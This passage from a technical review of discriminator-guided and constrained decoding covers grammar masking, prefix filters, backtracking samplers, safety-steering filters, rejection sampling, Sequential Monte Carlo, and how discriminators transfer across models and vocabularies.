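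The comparison with online sampling is less informative. ASAp approaches the right distribution as it draws more samples, but running it to convergence took too long, so Özgü and colleagues stopped it at 100 samples per grammar. It was then further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. The comparison does establish that SHIM takes less total time than ASAp beyond about 260 outputs. Drawing SHIM's 1,000 training samples one after another takes about an hour, but each later output takes 14 seconds less than with ASAp.

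The binary-digit example gives a sense of scale for these divergences. SHIM's developers measure the divergence of the target from each method's distribution. By that measure, masking scores 0.47 in the example, close to its worst result on the real grammars, 0.52. On the easiest grammar, masking scored only 0.006 and left almost nothing to correct.

The measurement can also miss errors on valid outputs that the base model rarely produces. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from the base model, kept the valid ones, and compared the methods only on those. A valid output that the base model almost never produces would probably be missing from this set, even if masking produced it half the time. If 00000 were missing from the set in the digit example, masking would get a perfect score, because it treats the other sixteen strings correctly. The estimates for SHIM did stay stable as the set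 grew, at least on the four grammars where they checked this.

The first version of the SHIM paper, from August 2026, reported "up to 113×" lower divergence than masking. That figure comes from the most favourable grammar, where the divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.0022. The revised version leads with the average improvement of four to five times.

The results on database queries were mixed. Özgü and colleagues took four tasks from Spider, a dataset of questions to translate into SQL, and built a grammar for each task from the names in its database.

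| Query | Masking | Online sampling | Small network | Logistic regression | Candidate token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store products | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Entertainment awards | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| Election | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Theme park | 0.06 | – | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The two full versions of SHIM beat masking on three of the four queries, but they did so much worse on the election query that all three averages are about 0.20. Four queries are too few to say which pattern is typical.

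The version that is given only the candidate token did best on the store query and very badly on the awards query. The store query searches for the text "Scanner", and once the base model starts spelling that out, the next token provides nearly all the information needed. The awards database has columns with nearly identical names, such as "Num_of_Audience" and "NumOfAudience", so whether a token is right depends on where it appears.

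The election query is the only one that joins two tables. Özgü and colleagues point out that a single token can't show which table a column belongs to, but they don't explain why the full versions also failed. The cause may be that the parser and lexer states leave out something that matters for this query. Two prefixes with the same states get the same estimate, even if the base model would finish them very differently.

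Online sampling did worst on SQL, where it averaged 80 seconds per output, compared with under 5 for SHIM, even though the experimenters had simplified one grammar for it. With a full SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce a single output. The experiments did not test whether SHIM's queries return the right data.

### Filters that people can read

Many useful checks go beyond grammar. A grammatical program can still fail to compile because it calls a function that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues noticed that a given model tends to repeat a few such mistakes, and they built PALLA, a system that turns these mistakes into short Python functions called prefix filters. Each filter checks the text so far and either rejects it or lets it through. A set of filters is therefore a discriminator with only two possible estimates, one for prefixes that are almost certain to fail and one for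 all the others.

PALLA samples outputs from the base model, runs the checker on them and groups the failures by error message. It gives each group to a larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, which proposes filters. PALLA keeps a filter only if it catches some of the failures and rejects no more than 1% of valid outputs. Because filters change which errors the model makes, Kim and colleagues repeated the process twice on the filtered outputs.

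When a filter rejects a prefix during generation, the sampler discards the whole output, rules out that prefix and starts again. In the binary-digit example, a filter that rejects 01 and the other dead ends would discard those strings instead of forcing them to become 00000, so 00000 would keep its correct share of 1 in 17. In theory, filters that never reject a valid output keep the valid outputs in their original proportions, but Kim and colleagues did not measure this.

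They tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The checkers included a TypeScript compiler, a compiler for MLIR (a language that compilers use internally), a chemistry program that recognises impossible molecules, and a search for private details in summaries of conversations with an HR department.

Filters helped most where the model often failed. They raised the share of TypeScript programs that compiled from 16% to 70% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the share of valid MLIR functions from 27.5% to 71% for Qwen2.5-14B. A grammar mask did poorly on MLIR because it can't rule out invented operators. On SQL queries, only the smallest model improved by a statistically significant amount, from 25% to 38%. Models that already did well gained little because they produced few failures to learn from. Gemma's TypeScript compiled 95% of the time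 without filters, and its 25 failures were too few to produce useful filters.

A higher pass rate did not always lead to more solved tasks. With the filters, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 29 of 50 TypeScript tasks within ten attempts, up from 13. (The main text gives the starting figure as 16, but the appendix gives 13 and a gain of 16, which is consistent with 29.) For the other models, the filters added at most two solved tasks, even where many more programs compiled. The filters protected privacy while keeping about as many permitted facts in the summaries as before.

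Discarded attempts use up tokens. On MLIR, the filters increased the number of tokens per output by 60% on average. At that rate, Qwen2.5-14B would use about 2.3 times the tokens of one ordinary output for each valid function, while plain rejection sampling would use 3.6 times. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on TypeScript, rejection sampling would probably use fewer tokens than the filters. The filters raised the average from 46 tokens per output to 467, and 30% of the outputs still didn't compile. If all tasks were equally hard, sampling and compiling until a program passed would take about 290 tokens. Rejection sampling would use more than this because some tasks are harder than others, but Kim and colleagues did not include it as a baseline.

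The filters are easy to inspect, so they also show what the models get wrong. One filter for Qwen2.5-7B flags three nonexistent MLIR operators from the softmax family, and it triggered 130 times while the model produced 200 functions. The model's 20 MLIR filters together caught 74% of its invalid functions, and the three most active caught 52%.

The filters missed some errors. Llama often used a database column called "results.status", which doesn't exist. PALLA rejected a filter against it because a real column, "results.statusId", starts the same way. Kim and colleagues present this as a limit of prefix filters, but it looks more like a limit of the filter that GPT-5.4-mini proposed, since a filter that checked one more character could tell the two names apart.

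Different models often make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues ran each model's filters on the other models' invalid outputs and counted how many the filters caught.

| Domain | Caught from the same model | Caught from other models |
|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 69% | 24% |
| Molecules | 57% | 14% |
| SQL | 36% | 23% |
| Summaries | 83% | 68% |
| TypeScript | 69% | 65% |

Even models from the same family made different errors. The MLIR filters for Qwen2.5-14B caught 85% of that model's errors but only 12% of Qwen2.5-7B's. In summaries, however, all five models made the same mistake of mentioning people's names.

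The TypeScript figure is misleading because a filter can catch another model's errors by rejecting nearly everything that model writes. One filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any output that starts with blank space, which is safe for that model because its outputs that start this way almost always fail. But Gemma often starts valid programs with a blank line, so the same filter caught all of its invalid programs and would also have rejected many of its valid ones.

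## What happens when the discriminator is wrong?

Discriminators are never exact. A discriminator may have been trained on too few passing outputs, it may estimate a 0.3% chance as 10% at the token where the difference matters, or it may be guiding a base model it was not trained on. The damage depends on how errors combine over the length of a text and whether anything corrects them afterwards.

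### How errors add up

Meng and colleagues measure the discriminator's error as a ratio. Suppose that for every prefix the estimate $\hat R$ lies between $1/\delta$ and $\delta$ times the true success probability $R$. For outputs of $L$ tokens, the guided distribution $q$ then satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q)<(2L+2)\ln\delta$$

If the estimates are also consistent, meaning that each one equals the weighted average of the estimates one token later, the bound shrinks to $2\ln\delta$. For 100 tokens and estimates within about 10% of the truth ($\delta=1.1$), the bound is 0.19 instead of 19.3.

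Rescaling causes the difference. Over a whole output, the estimates for intermediate prefixes cancel just as the true success probabilities do, even if the estimates are wrong. Only the first and last estimates remain, and each can be off by a factor of $\delta$. But the program also rescales the weights at every token so that they sum to 1. This is unnecessary when the estimates are consistent, but when they aren't, each rescaling can add an error of a factor of up to $\delta^2$, and these errors don't cancel.

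Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a consistent discriminator is exactly right about a slightly different scoring rule for complete outputs. Guidance then samples correctly for that rule rather than the intended one, regardless of the text's length. Training on inherited labels does not ensure consistency, which is why NADO's training includes a penalty for inconsistency.

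The bound that grows with length is very loose. The base model's distribution is only $-\ln R$ from the target, or 4.6 for a pass rate of 1%, so a guarantee of 19.3 is weaker than what the base model achieves without guidance. Applying Hoeffding's lemma at each token gives a much better bound of $L(\ln\delta)^2/2$, which is 0.45 here. Small errors still accumulate, but far more slowly than the original bound suggests.

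Both bounds also assume that the discriminator's estimate is within a finite factor of the true success probability. A neural network cannot satisfy this for a prefix that cannot lead to success, because the true probability is zero and any positive estimate is too high by an infinite factor.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example of how a harmless-looking error compounds. The base model writes a, b or c with equal probability, and the checker passes strings without a c. The discriminator is exact, except that its estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a. The guided model never writes c, but it picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance between the guided model's distribution and the correct one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs, is about 19% for strings of 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 and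 98% for 10,000.

All of these strings pass, and someone reading a single string would hardly notice the extra a's. The error matters if the guided model is supposed to reproduce the conditional distribution, but it matters much less if the user just wants an output that passes.

In the other example, the discriminator is always one token late. The target distribution makes each binary digit a 1 about 73% of the time. The discriminator's estimate for a prefix is the correct value for that prefix without its last digit, so 0 and 1 always get the same score. Guidance therefore has no effect, even though no estimate is off by more than a factor of two. One digit later, the estimate shows whether the previous choice was good, but by then an ordinary sampler can't change it.

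### A sampler that can go back

VGB, the sampler that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step it weighs the following moves and picks one at random in proportion to its weight:

- add token $v$, with weight $p(v\mid y_{<t})\,\hat R(y_{<t},v)$, as in ordinary guidance
- delete the last token, with weight $\hat R$ of the current prefix.

The version they analyse also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.

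With these weights, the sampler in the long run moves from any prefix to a given extension as often as it moves back. A complete output has only one neighbour, the same text without its last token. The sampler therefore visits each complete output in proportion to $p(y)\hat R(y)$. If the exact checker scores complete outputs, this is $p(y)C(y)$, the target distribution. Wrong estimates for prefixes affect how long the sampler takes, but they don't change the proportions among complete outputs.

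Deleting tokens makes the sampler slower. When the discriminator's estimates are exact, the weights for adding each possible next token sum to the weight for deleting the last one, because the probability of success at any point is the average of the success probabilities one token later. The sampler is therefore equally likely to add or delete a token, and such a random walk takes about $L^2$ moves to reach length $L$, or about 10,000 moves for 100 tokens.

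The main theorem assumes that every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth and that the exact checker scores complete outputs. The number of steps needed to get as close to the target as desired then grows as $L^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$, apart from logarithmic factors. After those steps, the sampler may still be in the middle of a text, so it may have to start over about $L$ times, which brings the total to about $L^3$ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a known modification reduces the total to $L^2$.

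They also prove a much weaker guarantee for when errors are small only on average over the target's own prefixes and there is no exact checker at the end. For 100 tokens, it ensures only that 90% of what the target distribution produces is less than 48,000 times rarer than it should be.

Ordinary training may not ensure that even that assumption holds, because it controls the average error on the *base model's* outputs. Suppose the base model generates 40 random binary digits and the checker accepts exactly one string. During the first 20 digits, the success probability never exceeds one in a million. A discriminator that outputs zero there is wrong by less than a millionth, so its squared error is almost zero. But any sampler using it would have to guess those 20 digits from about a million possibilities, and backtracking would not help.

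### What backtracking achieves in practice

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with very small discriminators. In one experiment, a transformer trained mostly on square brackets had to complete a sequence of 16 round brackets so that the brackets balanced. The discriminator used a separate network for each length, each with one hidden layer of 64 units. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method, with no final checker.

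| Method | Pass rate | Distinct passing completions | Steps per completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Tokenwise guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8, one token at a time | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32, blocks of 8 tokens | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Momentum makes the sampler less likely to reverse direction. Choosing the best candidate at every token gives the highest pass rate but keeps producing the same few answers. VGB also has a high pass rate, and its answers are more varied.

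If an exact checker is available, the pass rate is a poor reason to backtrack, because tokenwise guidance with restarts would need about 29 steps for each passing completion and VGB would need 422. The reason to use VGB would have to be that it samples from the right distribution. On 12 difficult prefixes, with the exact checker applied at the end, its error in the positions of opening brackets averaged 0.25, compared with 0.39 for tokenwise guidance. However, plain rejection sampling has no such error and took 604 steps on average, so VGB, at 416, gives up exactness for only modestly fewer steps. The momentum version was much faster but no closer to the target than tokenwise guidance.

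The Python experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to write a valid test for a function that appends an item to a list, such as a line asserting that appending "asd" to [3,2] gives [3,2,"asd"]. The discriminator had a single hidden layer of eight neurons and took an average of the base model's hidden states as input. Both samplers used the exact checker at the end, so all 1,000 outputs from each were valid.

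VGB came closer than tokenwise guidance to the correct distribution of list lengths, with an error of 70 compared with 92, a gap of about two standard errors. The samplers did about equally well on the types of items in the lists and on the share of distinct tests. In a further test of accuracy, the benefit of backtracking disappeared when the discriminator read only the hidden state of the latest token, so the benefit seems to depend on what the discriminator takes as input.

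Backtracking can also help without a trained discriminator. Rohatgi and colleagues asked the same model for a sentence without the letter "e". With ordinary masking, one output included "two hamburgars" because the mask blocked the correct spelling after the model had started the word. VGB used a crude estimate that assumes a fixed risk of failure per token. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a broad range of values for that risk.

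In all these experiments, VGB stopped at the first complete output it reached. Stopping there saves time, but the theorem does not cover it, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that it can bias the results.

### Leaving good outputs alone

A wrong discriminator can also do harm by changing outputs that were already acceptable. This matters most when the base model already does well, as chat models usually do on safety. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) calls these changes unnecessary interventions. Controlled Decoding's exponential rule changes the odds at every token where the discriminator's estimates for the options differ, even if all the options are safe.

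Their alternative is a filter with a threshold $c$. It removes every token whose estimated success probability is below $c$ and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. In practice, the program draws a batch of candidates from the base model and accepts the first whose estimate is at least $c$. If there is none, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate.

With exact estimates, the filter never makes a safe answer less likely overall, and there is a limit on how many safe answers it disturbs. Suppose the base model answers every prompt safely 80% of the time and $c=0.3$. Of the answers whose success probability ever drops below 0.3, fewer than 30% turn out safe, so there are fewer than three safe ones for every seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 answers only 20 are unsafe, so the filter can disturb at most 8.6 of the 80 safe ones, or 11%. If $s$ is the base model's chance of answering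 safely, the general bound for a single prompt is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}$$

Across many prompts, one takes an average of this quantity, weighted towards the safer prompts.

The guarantee no longer holds when a learned discriminator makes the estimates. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers from the base model, so that the filter would change no more than a chosen share of safe answers. This works no matter how bad the discriminator is, but it limits only changes to safe answers. A useless discriminator could meet the limit while letting every unsafe answer through.

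The filter also isn't designed to reproduce the conditional distribution. In the binary-digit example, 00000 should appear one time in 17, but no threshold achieves this. Any positive threshold up to 1/16 allows a first 0 and then forces the remaining zeros, as masking does, so 00000 appears half the time. Any higher threshold rules out a first 0, so 00000 never appears.

A hard threshold makes many errors irrelevant, because an error matters only if it puts a token on the wrong side. If every token's true value is more than 0.1 from the threshold, errors of up to 0.1 have no effect. With the exponential rule at a strength of $\lambda=10$, errors of that size can shift the next-token distribution by a total variation distance of up to 0.46. The hard threshold's advantage shrinks or reverses when many tokens' true values are near the threshold.

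Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B, using three datasets of safety-related prompts. They compared it with Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS, and gave all four methods the same discriminator, a small network that reads the base model's hidden states. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers were closest to the base model's. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to or better than that of the other methods. The difference came mainly from prompts that the base model already answered safely, where the other methods made the answers worse. On prompts that the base model answered unsafely, all four methods did about equally well.

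They also added random noise to the estimates. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers with no added noise and at the highest noise level, where the noise varied twice as much as the estimates.

| Dataset | No guidance | Filter | Filter, noisy | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
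| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

Einbinder and colleagues read this as evidence that the filter is more robust, because it was ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons. But it was already ahead without noise, and on two of the three datasets noise hurt it more than it hurt Controlled Decoding. Controlled Decoding also ran at $\lambda=0.2$, chosen to match the two methods' constraints. At that strength the discriminator can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so noise could have little effect.

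More seriously, the baselines did not include rejection sampling, which never changes a safe answer. At these pass rates, it would need only 1.2 to 1.3 answers per prompt on average if all prompts were equally risky, and more if the failures cluster on a few prompts. But a judge has to check every complete answer, and the user has to wait for the result.

### Giving the checker the last word

Rejection sampling also works on top of guidance. It runs the checker on each finished output and discards the failures, so every output that remains passes. If a discriminator raises the pass rate from 1% to 50%, getting a passing output takes two tries on average instead of 100.

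Kim and colleagues, whose 3SAT argument rules out a fast exact model in general, worked out what this repairs in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. Their method, GUARD, samples from an approximate model $a$ until an output passes. Let $A$ be the share of its outputs that pass, and $a_C$ the distribution of those outputs. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,a_C)-\log A$$

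The approximate model's distance from the target is exactly the sum of the error that remains after rejection and a term that grows with the share of outputs rejected. A better approximation therefore lowers the maximum for both. The formula holds for any approximate model, including one guided by a discriminator. The earlier figure for estimates within about 10% over 100 tokens was 0.45, which means that at least 64% of the guided outputs will pass the rejection step.

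GUARD's approximate model is a fine-tuned copy of the base model rather than a guided one. In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". In the other, a version of GPT-2 had to end a story that opened gloomily with a sentence that a classifier scored as very positive.

| Task | Base model's pass rate | Average tries | GUARD's pass rate | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
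| "Amazing" | 0.23% | 435 | 41.6% | 2.4 |
| Positive ending | 0.5% | 200 | 30.6% | 3.3 |

Training for the first task used 800,000 samples. Each output then takes about 430 fewer samples, so after about 1,850 outputs the training has saved as many samples as it used.

Rejection removes the failures but leaves any bias among the outputs that pass. Kim and colleagues show this with a version that prompts the base model to use "amazing" and discards the failures. The prompted model passes often, but it tends to put the word near the beginning, and its texts are more alike, with an average similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.37 for both the target distribution and the fine-tuned version. In the example with a, b and c, rejection would do nothing, because every string already passes.

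### Keeping several drafts

Correcting that kind of bias takes weights. Sequential Monte Carlo writes several drafts of the text in parallel, usually called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each draft by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution $q$ such as a masked or guided distribution.
2. Give each draft the weight
$$w=\frac{\phi(y_{\le t})}{\phi(y_{<t})\;q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$
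3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that good drafts are copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

Here $\phi$ is a score for unfinished text, which *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls a prefix potential. It must equal $p(y)C(y)$, up to a constant, once the output is complete, but until then it can be any reasonable guess.

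The binary-digit example shows how the weights undo the distortion from masking. Let $\phi$ be the base model's probability of the prefix, or zero if the prefix has no valid ending. Half the drafts start with 0. The mask forces their second digit to be 0, although the base model would write 0 only half the time, so these drafts get a weight of 1/2. The same happens at each of the three remaining digits, so the weight of each of these drafts falls to 1/16. Drafts that start with 1 keep a weight of 1. The share of 00000 therefore approaches the correct value, 1/17.

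The frequency of 00000 only approaches 1/17, because the correction needs enough drafts to compare. With a single draft, 00000 still appears half the time. If we weight the drafts once at the end and pick one, it appears 28% of the time with two drafts and just under 7% with 16.

A discriminator can improve both the proposal and the score. If $\phi$ also includes the success probability, a draft that starts with 0 gets its weight of 1/16 immediately instead of over four more digits. When an estimate is wrong, later weights correct it, because the final score comes from the exact checker. But with a finite number of drafts, if an estimate is far too low, every copy of a good draft may disappear early on, and the method cannot recover it.

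Dang and colleagues measured how much a better proposal helps. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate 500 questions into database queries and counted a query as correct if it returned the right result. Their improved mask accounts for the remaining token budget, and their third proposal adds a hidden Markov model's forecast to this mask.

| Proposal | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
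| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Budget-aware mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Mask with forecast | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Increasing the number of drafts from one to eight mattered more than the choice of proposal. The forecast was best with four drafts and worst with one, since a single draft has nothing to correct its errors.

The forecast was also slow. On a function-calling task, the ordinary mask made each token 1.08 times slower than unconstrained generation, and the budget-aware mask made it 1.10 times slower. The forecast made it 3.1 to 10.2 times slower, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. If those slowdowns carry over to database queries and computing time grows in proportion to the number of drafts, eight drafts with the budget-aware mask take less computing time than four with the forecast and give slightly better results.

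For function calls in JSON, using more drafts did not fix the ordinary mask's failures. About 95% of its outputs were valid with 4 or 16 drafts, while the other two proposals always produced valid JSON. Accuracy with the largest forecast model rose from 66.5% with one draft to 71.5% with eight, and using 16 added only 0.1 points more.

In the basic method, a few drafts can end up with nearly all the weight, which wastes the work on the rest. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) addresses this known weakness for diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right.

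### When the checker itself is wrong

All these corrections rely on the discriminator, so none of them can fix its mistakes. Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs have the wanted property, and the discriminator passes all of these but also 1% of the others. About half of the outputs that pass are then false positives, and even a perfect sampler from those outputs would return false positives about half the time.

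Exact conditioning doesn't amplify the discriminator's mistakes, because false positives are no more common among its outputs than among the base model's outputs that pass the discriminator. Methods that push for the highest possible score have no such limit. If the discriminator gives its highest scores to outputs it misjudges, strong guidance will favour those outputs.

Meng and colleagues concede that their formality classifier may react to superficial features, and some of the translations are consistent with this. For the Spanish "donde hay problemas", the unguided model wrote "where there's trouble." and the guided model changed only the capitalization, writing "Where there's trouble." The human reference was "That's when trouble arises." In another example, the guided translation still contained an "uh" and a repeated "you're".

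A discriminator's mistakes are hard to detect when the same model labels its training data and evaluates the results. In the safety experiments by Einbinder and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the training answers as safe or unsafe and later judged whether the guided answers were harmless. If Llama consistently misses some kind of harm, the discriminator will learn to allow that harm, and the reported safety rate will not reflect it. Detecting the error would take a different judge or human raters.

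## Which other models can the discriminator be attached to?

A discriminator connects to the base model through its input and its output. It takes in the text so far, either as tokens or as the base model's activations, and returns scores that a program has to match to the base model's tokens. Another model can replace the base model only if both connections still work. Even then, the scores may be wrong for the new model.

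### What the discriminator reads

Discriminators that take text as input are easy to attach to other models. FUDGE's recurrent networks and RAD's GPT-2 Small process the tokens themselves, so they run in the same way whichever model generated them. *Length Value Model* also uses a separate model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to score tokens for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Other discriminators read the base model's hidden states. This takes little computation because the base model has already processed the text. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIFT, a linear scorer for complete answers. SWIFT has two weights for each number in the hidden states of every layer, or about 270,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. When SWIFT picked one of 64 answers to each maths problem, that model's accuracy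 rose from 47.2% to 62.6%. The best large reward model in the comparison, with 7.5 billion parameters, reached 53.4%.

Hidden states can also improve a weak forecaster. The hidden Markov models described earlier make almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as after "they fired the employee after just one". In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) added a linear layer that takes the base model's hidden state as input and sets the starting point for the forecast. This makes "season" a more likely continuation of the phrase about the coach. Guidance with this layer increased generation time by only 14%.

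However, such a layer fits only one model. SWIFT has about 180,000 weights on Llama-3.2-3B and 300,000 on Ministral-8B, because these models differ from Llama-3.1-8B in the number or width of their layers. The small network that Rohatgi and colleagues used for Python tests has 896 inputs, one for each number in a hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B. A hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family, has 3,584 numbers.

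Matching sizes are not enough either. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers that are 4,096 numbers wide, so the same SWIFT scorer would run on both. But the order of those numbers is arbitrary. Shuffling them the same way in every layer and rearranging the weights to match would leave the model's text unchanged, but a scorer trained before the shuffle would produce nonsense. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a model's expected reward to a small set of positions in its hidden states. There is no reason to expect the same positions to hold that information in an independently trained model.

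Some information carries over between models. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes linear classifiers that use one model's activations to recognise which step of a solution it has reached. When applied to another model's activations, they recognised the first step almost perfectly. Predicting whether a solution will succeed is harder, though. I expect this kind of transfer to work best between a model and its fine-tuned versions, because they start from the same weights.

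A brute-force alternative is to keep the original base model running to process the new model's text. The discriminator then takes the original model's activations as input, as before. This adds little overhead if the original model is small, but moving SWIFT from Llama-3.1-8B to another model this way would mean running an extra model with eight billion parameters.

Some discriminators also depend on the base model for their output. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, trained one to favour tokens that comply with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chat model. It reads the base model's last hidden states, then scores each token using the base model's output vector for that token. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and one column per number in the hidden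 state. This matrix would be 128,256 by 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 152,064 by 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### What "the same vocabulary" means

A discriminator that scores one text at a time returns a single number, so its output doesn't depend on any vocabulary. One-pass scorers such as NADO return a list of scores, and each score is matched to a token only by its position in the list. If token 5,000 is "garden" in the source model and "tax" in the target model, guidance would adjust the probability of "tax" using the score for "garden". The text would come out wrong, but the program would run without an error message.

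The two models therefore need the same token numbering, and vocabularies of the same size can still be numbered differently. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) guided Llama 2 with Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral-7B. They described both models as using the Llama 2 tokenizer (the program that splits text into numbered tokens). Both vocabularies have 32,000 entries, but "Hello" is number 15,043 in Llama 2's and 22,557 in Mistral-7B's. This does not affect their own method, which scores text. But one of their baselines combines the models' token probabilities directly, so the mismatch may have made that baseline look worse than it is.

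Special tokens need a separate check. A base model and its chat version often share every ordinary token but end their outputs with different markers. A discriminator trained on one may have no useful score for the other's marker, and so give no useful guidance on when to stop. Qwen3 also has markers for the start and end of its reasoning, with token IDs that Qwen2.5 leaves unused.

A smaller problem is that developers often pad the list of scores to a length that suits the hardware. For example, Qwen2.5-3B returns 151,936 scores and Qwen2.5-7B returns 152,064, although both use the same 151,665 tokens. A program can drop the extra scores.

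Models of different sizes usually share a vocabulary if they belong to the same generation, but developers often change it for the next one.

| Models | Approximate vocabulary size |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | 50,000 |
| Llama 2, all sizes | 32,000 |
| Llama 3 to 3.3 | 128,000 |
| Llama 4 | 202,000 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 152,000 |
| Qwen3.5 | 250,000 |

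A one-pass discriminator built for Qwen2.5 could therefore be attached to Qwen3, apart from the new special tokens, but not to Qwen3.5.

### Re-encoding the text

If the vocabularies differ, the simplest solution is to convert the base model's tokens to plain text and encode that text with the discriminator's tokenizer. This works for any discriminator that scores one candidate at a time, including those of FUDGE and RAD, but it works less well when the two tokenizers split a word differently.

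Suppose the base model writes "world" as two tokens, "wor" and "ld", while the discriminator's vocabulary has one token for the whole word. Once the word is complete, re-encoding the text for the discriminator loses nothing. But the discriminator has to score "Hello wor" before the base model writes "ld". In the discriminator's training texts, "world" was always one token, so a separate "wor" was always the start of some other word.

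*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with the word "world" in OLMo2-1B, a small open language model. After "Hello", the model gives the token "world" a probability of 3%. After "Hello" and "wor", it gives "ld" only 0.05%, even though "world" is the obvious way to finish. A discriminator with this vocabulary could make the same mistake. If the checker required "world", the discriminator might give "wor" a low score, and guidance would steer the base model away from the required word.

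One could avoid this by scoring only at the ends of words, or by training the discriminator on texts that break off mid-word. Re-encoding also makes it harder to reuse stored activations. When the language model generates "ld", the discriminator's last token changes from "wor" to "world", and the program has to recompute that token's activations.

### Scoring chunks of text

Longer chunks of text make broken words less of a problem, since a chunk of many tokens can break a word only at its end. Zhou and colleagues take this approach in weak-to-strong search, which applies blockwise guidance to a large model but keeps several partial texts at each step instead of one.

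The scores come from two small language models, one of which is a version of the other tuned on people's preferences. Each reads the text in its own tokens, and the score is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_{\le t})}$$

This ratio is closely related to the success probability. If the tuned model were exactly the untuned one conditioned on a pass, the ratio would be $R(y_{\le t})/R$, the success probability of the prefix divided by that of the prompt. So the pair can act as a discriminator, but it predicts whether the *small untuned model* would finish the text successfully.

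Zhou and colleagues used Zephyr and its untuned version, each with seven billion parameters, to guide five other chat models on 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers against its own, with a correction for length. The win rate rose by 2.9 to 4.3 percentage points for every model, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which went from 34.4% to 37.9%. Zephyr itself won only about 10% of the time, so a weak model can improve a much stronger one. The method also raised the win rate of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI provides only through an API, from 16.0% to 20.1%. They used chunks of 100 tokens for that model because the API has to process the whole text again at every request.

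Like all blockwise guidance, the search can't control single tokens, so it can choose "world" only if the large model happens to write it in one of the samples. In a test on positive film reviews with GPT-2 models, which share a vocabulary, applying the same pair's scores to every token worked better than the search, at least at the best guidance strength. Zhou and colleagues suggest that replacing single words, such as "hate" with "love", is enough for that task. The search did better than the per-token method on summaries.

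### Translating scores token by token

A one-pass scorer can still control single tokens if a program translates its list of token scores into the other model's vocabulary. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) does this using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, as the guide. This guide isn't a trained discriminator, but the translation could be applied to any list of token scores.

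At each step, the program takes the guide's 50 most likely tokens, converts each to text and encodes it with the base model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, the program averages the two models' probabilities for it. When the models come from different families, about 12% of the guide's tokens become several tokens and need another rule.

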